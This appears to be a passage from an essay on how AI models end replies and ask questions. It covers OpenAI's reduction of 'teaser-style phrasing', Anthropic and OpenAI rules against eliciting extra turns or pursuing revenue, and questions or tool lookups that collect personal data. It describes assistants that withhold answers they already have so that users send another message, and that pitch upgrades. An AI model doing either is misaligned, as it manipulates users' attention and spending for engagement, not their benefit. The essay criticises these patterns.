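Many replies end with a question or an offer, and some of these are useful. OpenAI's Rochester reply, for example, ends by inviting users to say if they meant a different city, so they can easily correct the assumption. A reply can also withhold something and end with a question to make the user continue.

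In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". Its examples were "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". An assistant that writes the last of these presumably already has the three things and could have included them. The teaser makes the user send another message to get them and, unlike a Socratic tutor's question, doesn't teach the user anything. OpenAI didn't report how common these phrases had been or how much the update reduced them.

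Anthropic tells Claude not to ask users to stay or "try to elicit another turn" when they indicate that they are ready to stop. Willison interpreted similar wording in April as an attempt to make Claude less pushy. The rule doesn't cover users who haven't indicated that they are leaving, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a teaser after an ordinary answer.

OpenAI also bars its models from pursuing revenue for the company. In its example, a user on the free plan is considering an upgrade but has little money that month and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved reply compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough. By the same reasoning, the model shouldn't ask what the user does for a living to find a better sales pitch.

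### Questions that collect personal data

Questions about a user's age, health or politics can improve an answer, but they also give the company sensitive information. As with any clarifying question, the assistant has no reason to ask if no likely answer would change its reply. Anthropic's medicine rule meets this standard because a child's age and weight determine what the label recommends, but a question about the child's name would not meet it.

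A detail may pass the test and still be too private to ask for, given how much it would improve the answer. The voting rule handles this well because Claude gives its neutral overview before asking about priorities, so people can see what they would get without answering and decide whether to reveal more.

OpenAI applies a similar standard when an agent passes data to someone else. Its models should be wary of tools and websites that request information the task doesn't require. In one example, a user gives their income and Social Security number and asks whether they qualify for a tax credit. A website offers an instant check if the assistant puts both in a web address. In the approved reply, the assistant looks for a more trustworthy source and answers using only the income. When an agent needs to send sensitive data, OpenAI wants it to tell the user what it will send and who will receive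 it.

An assistant that asks fewer questions may still collect as much data. In its prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model to look for a tool that can identify the team before asking a user who wants to know whether "my team" won last night. It also tells Claude that it needs no permission to search for such tools, which may give it access to the user's location, calendar or past conversations. This saves the user from repeating information the service already has, but a question would have let them decide whether to provide it.
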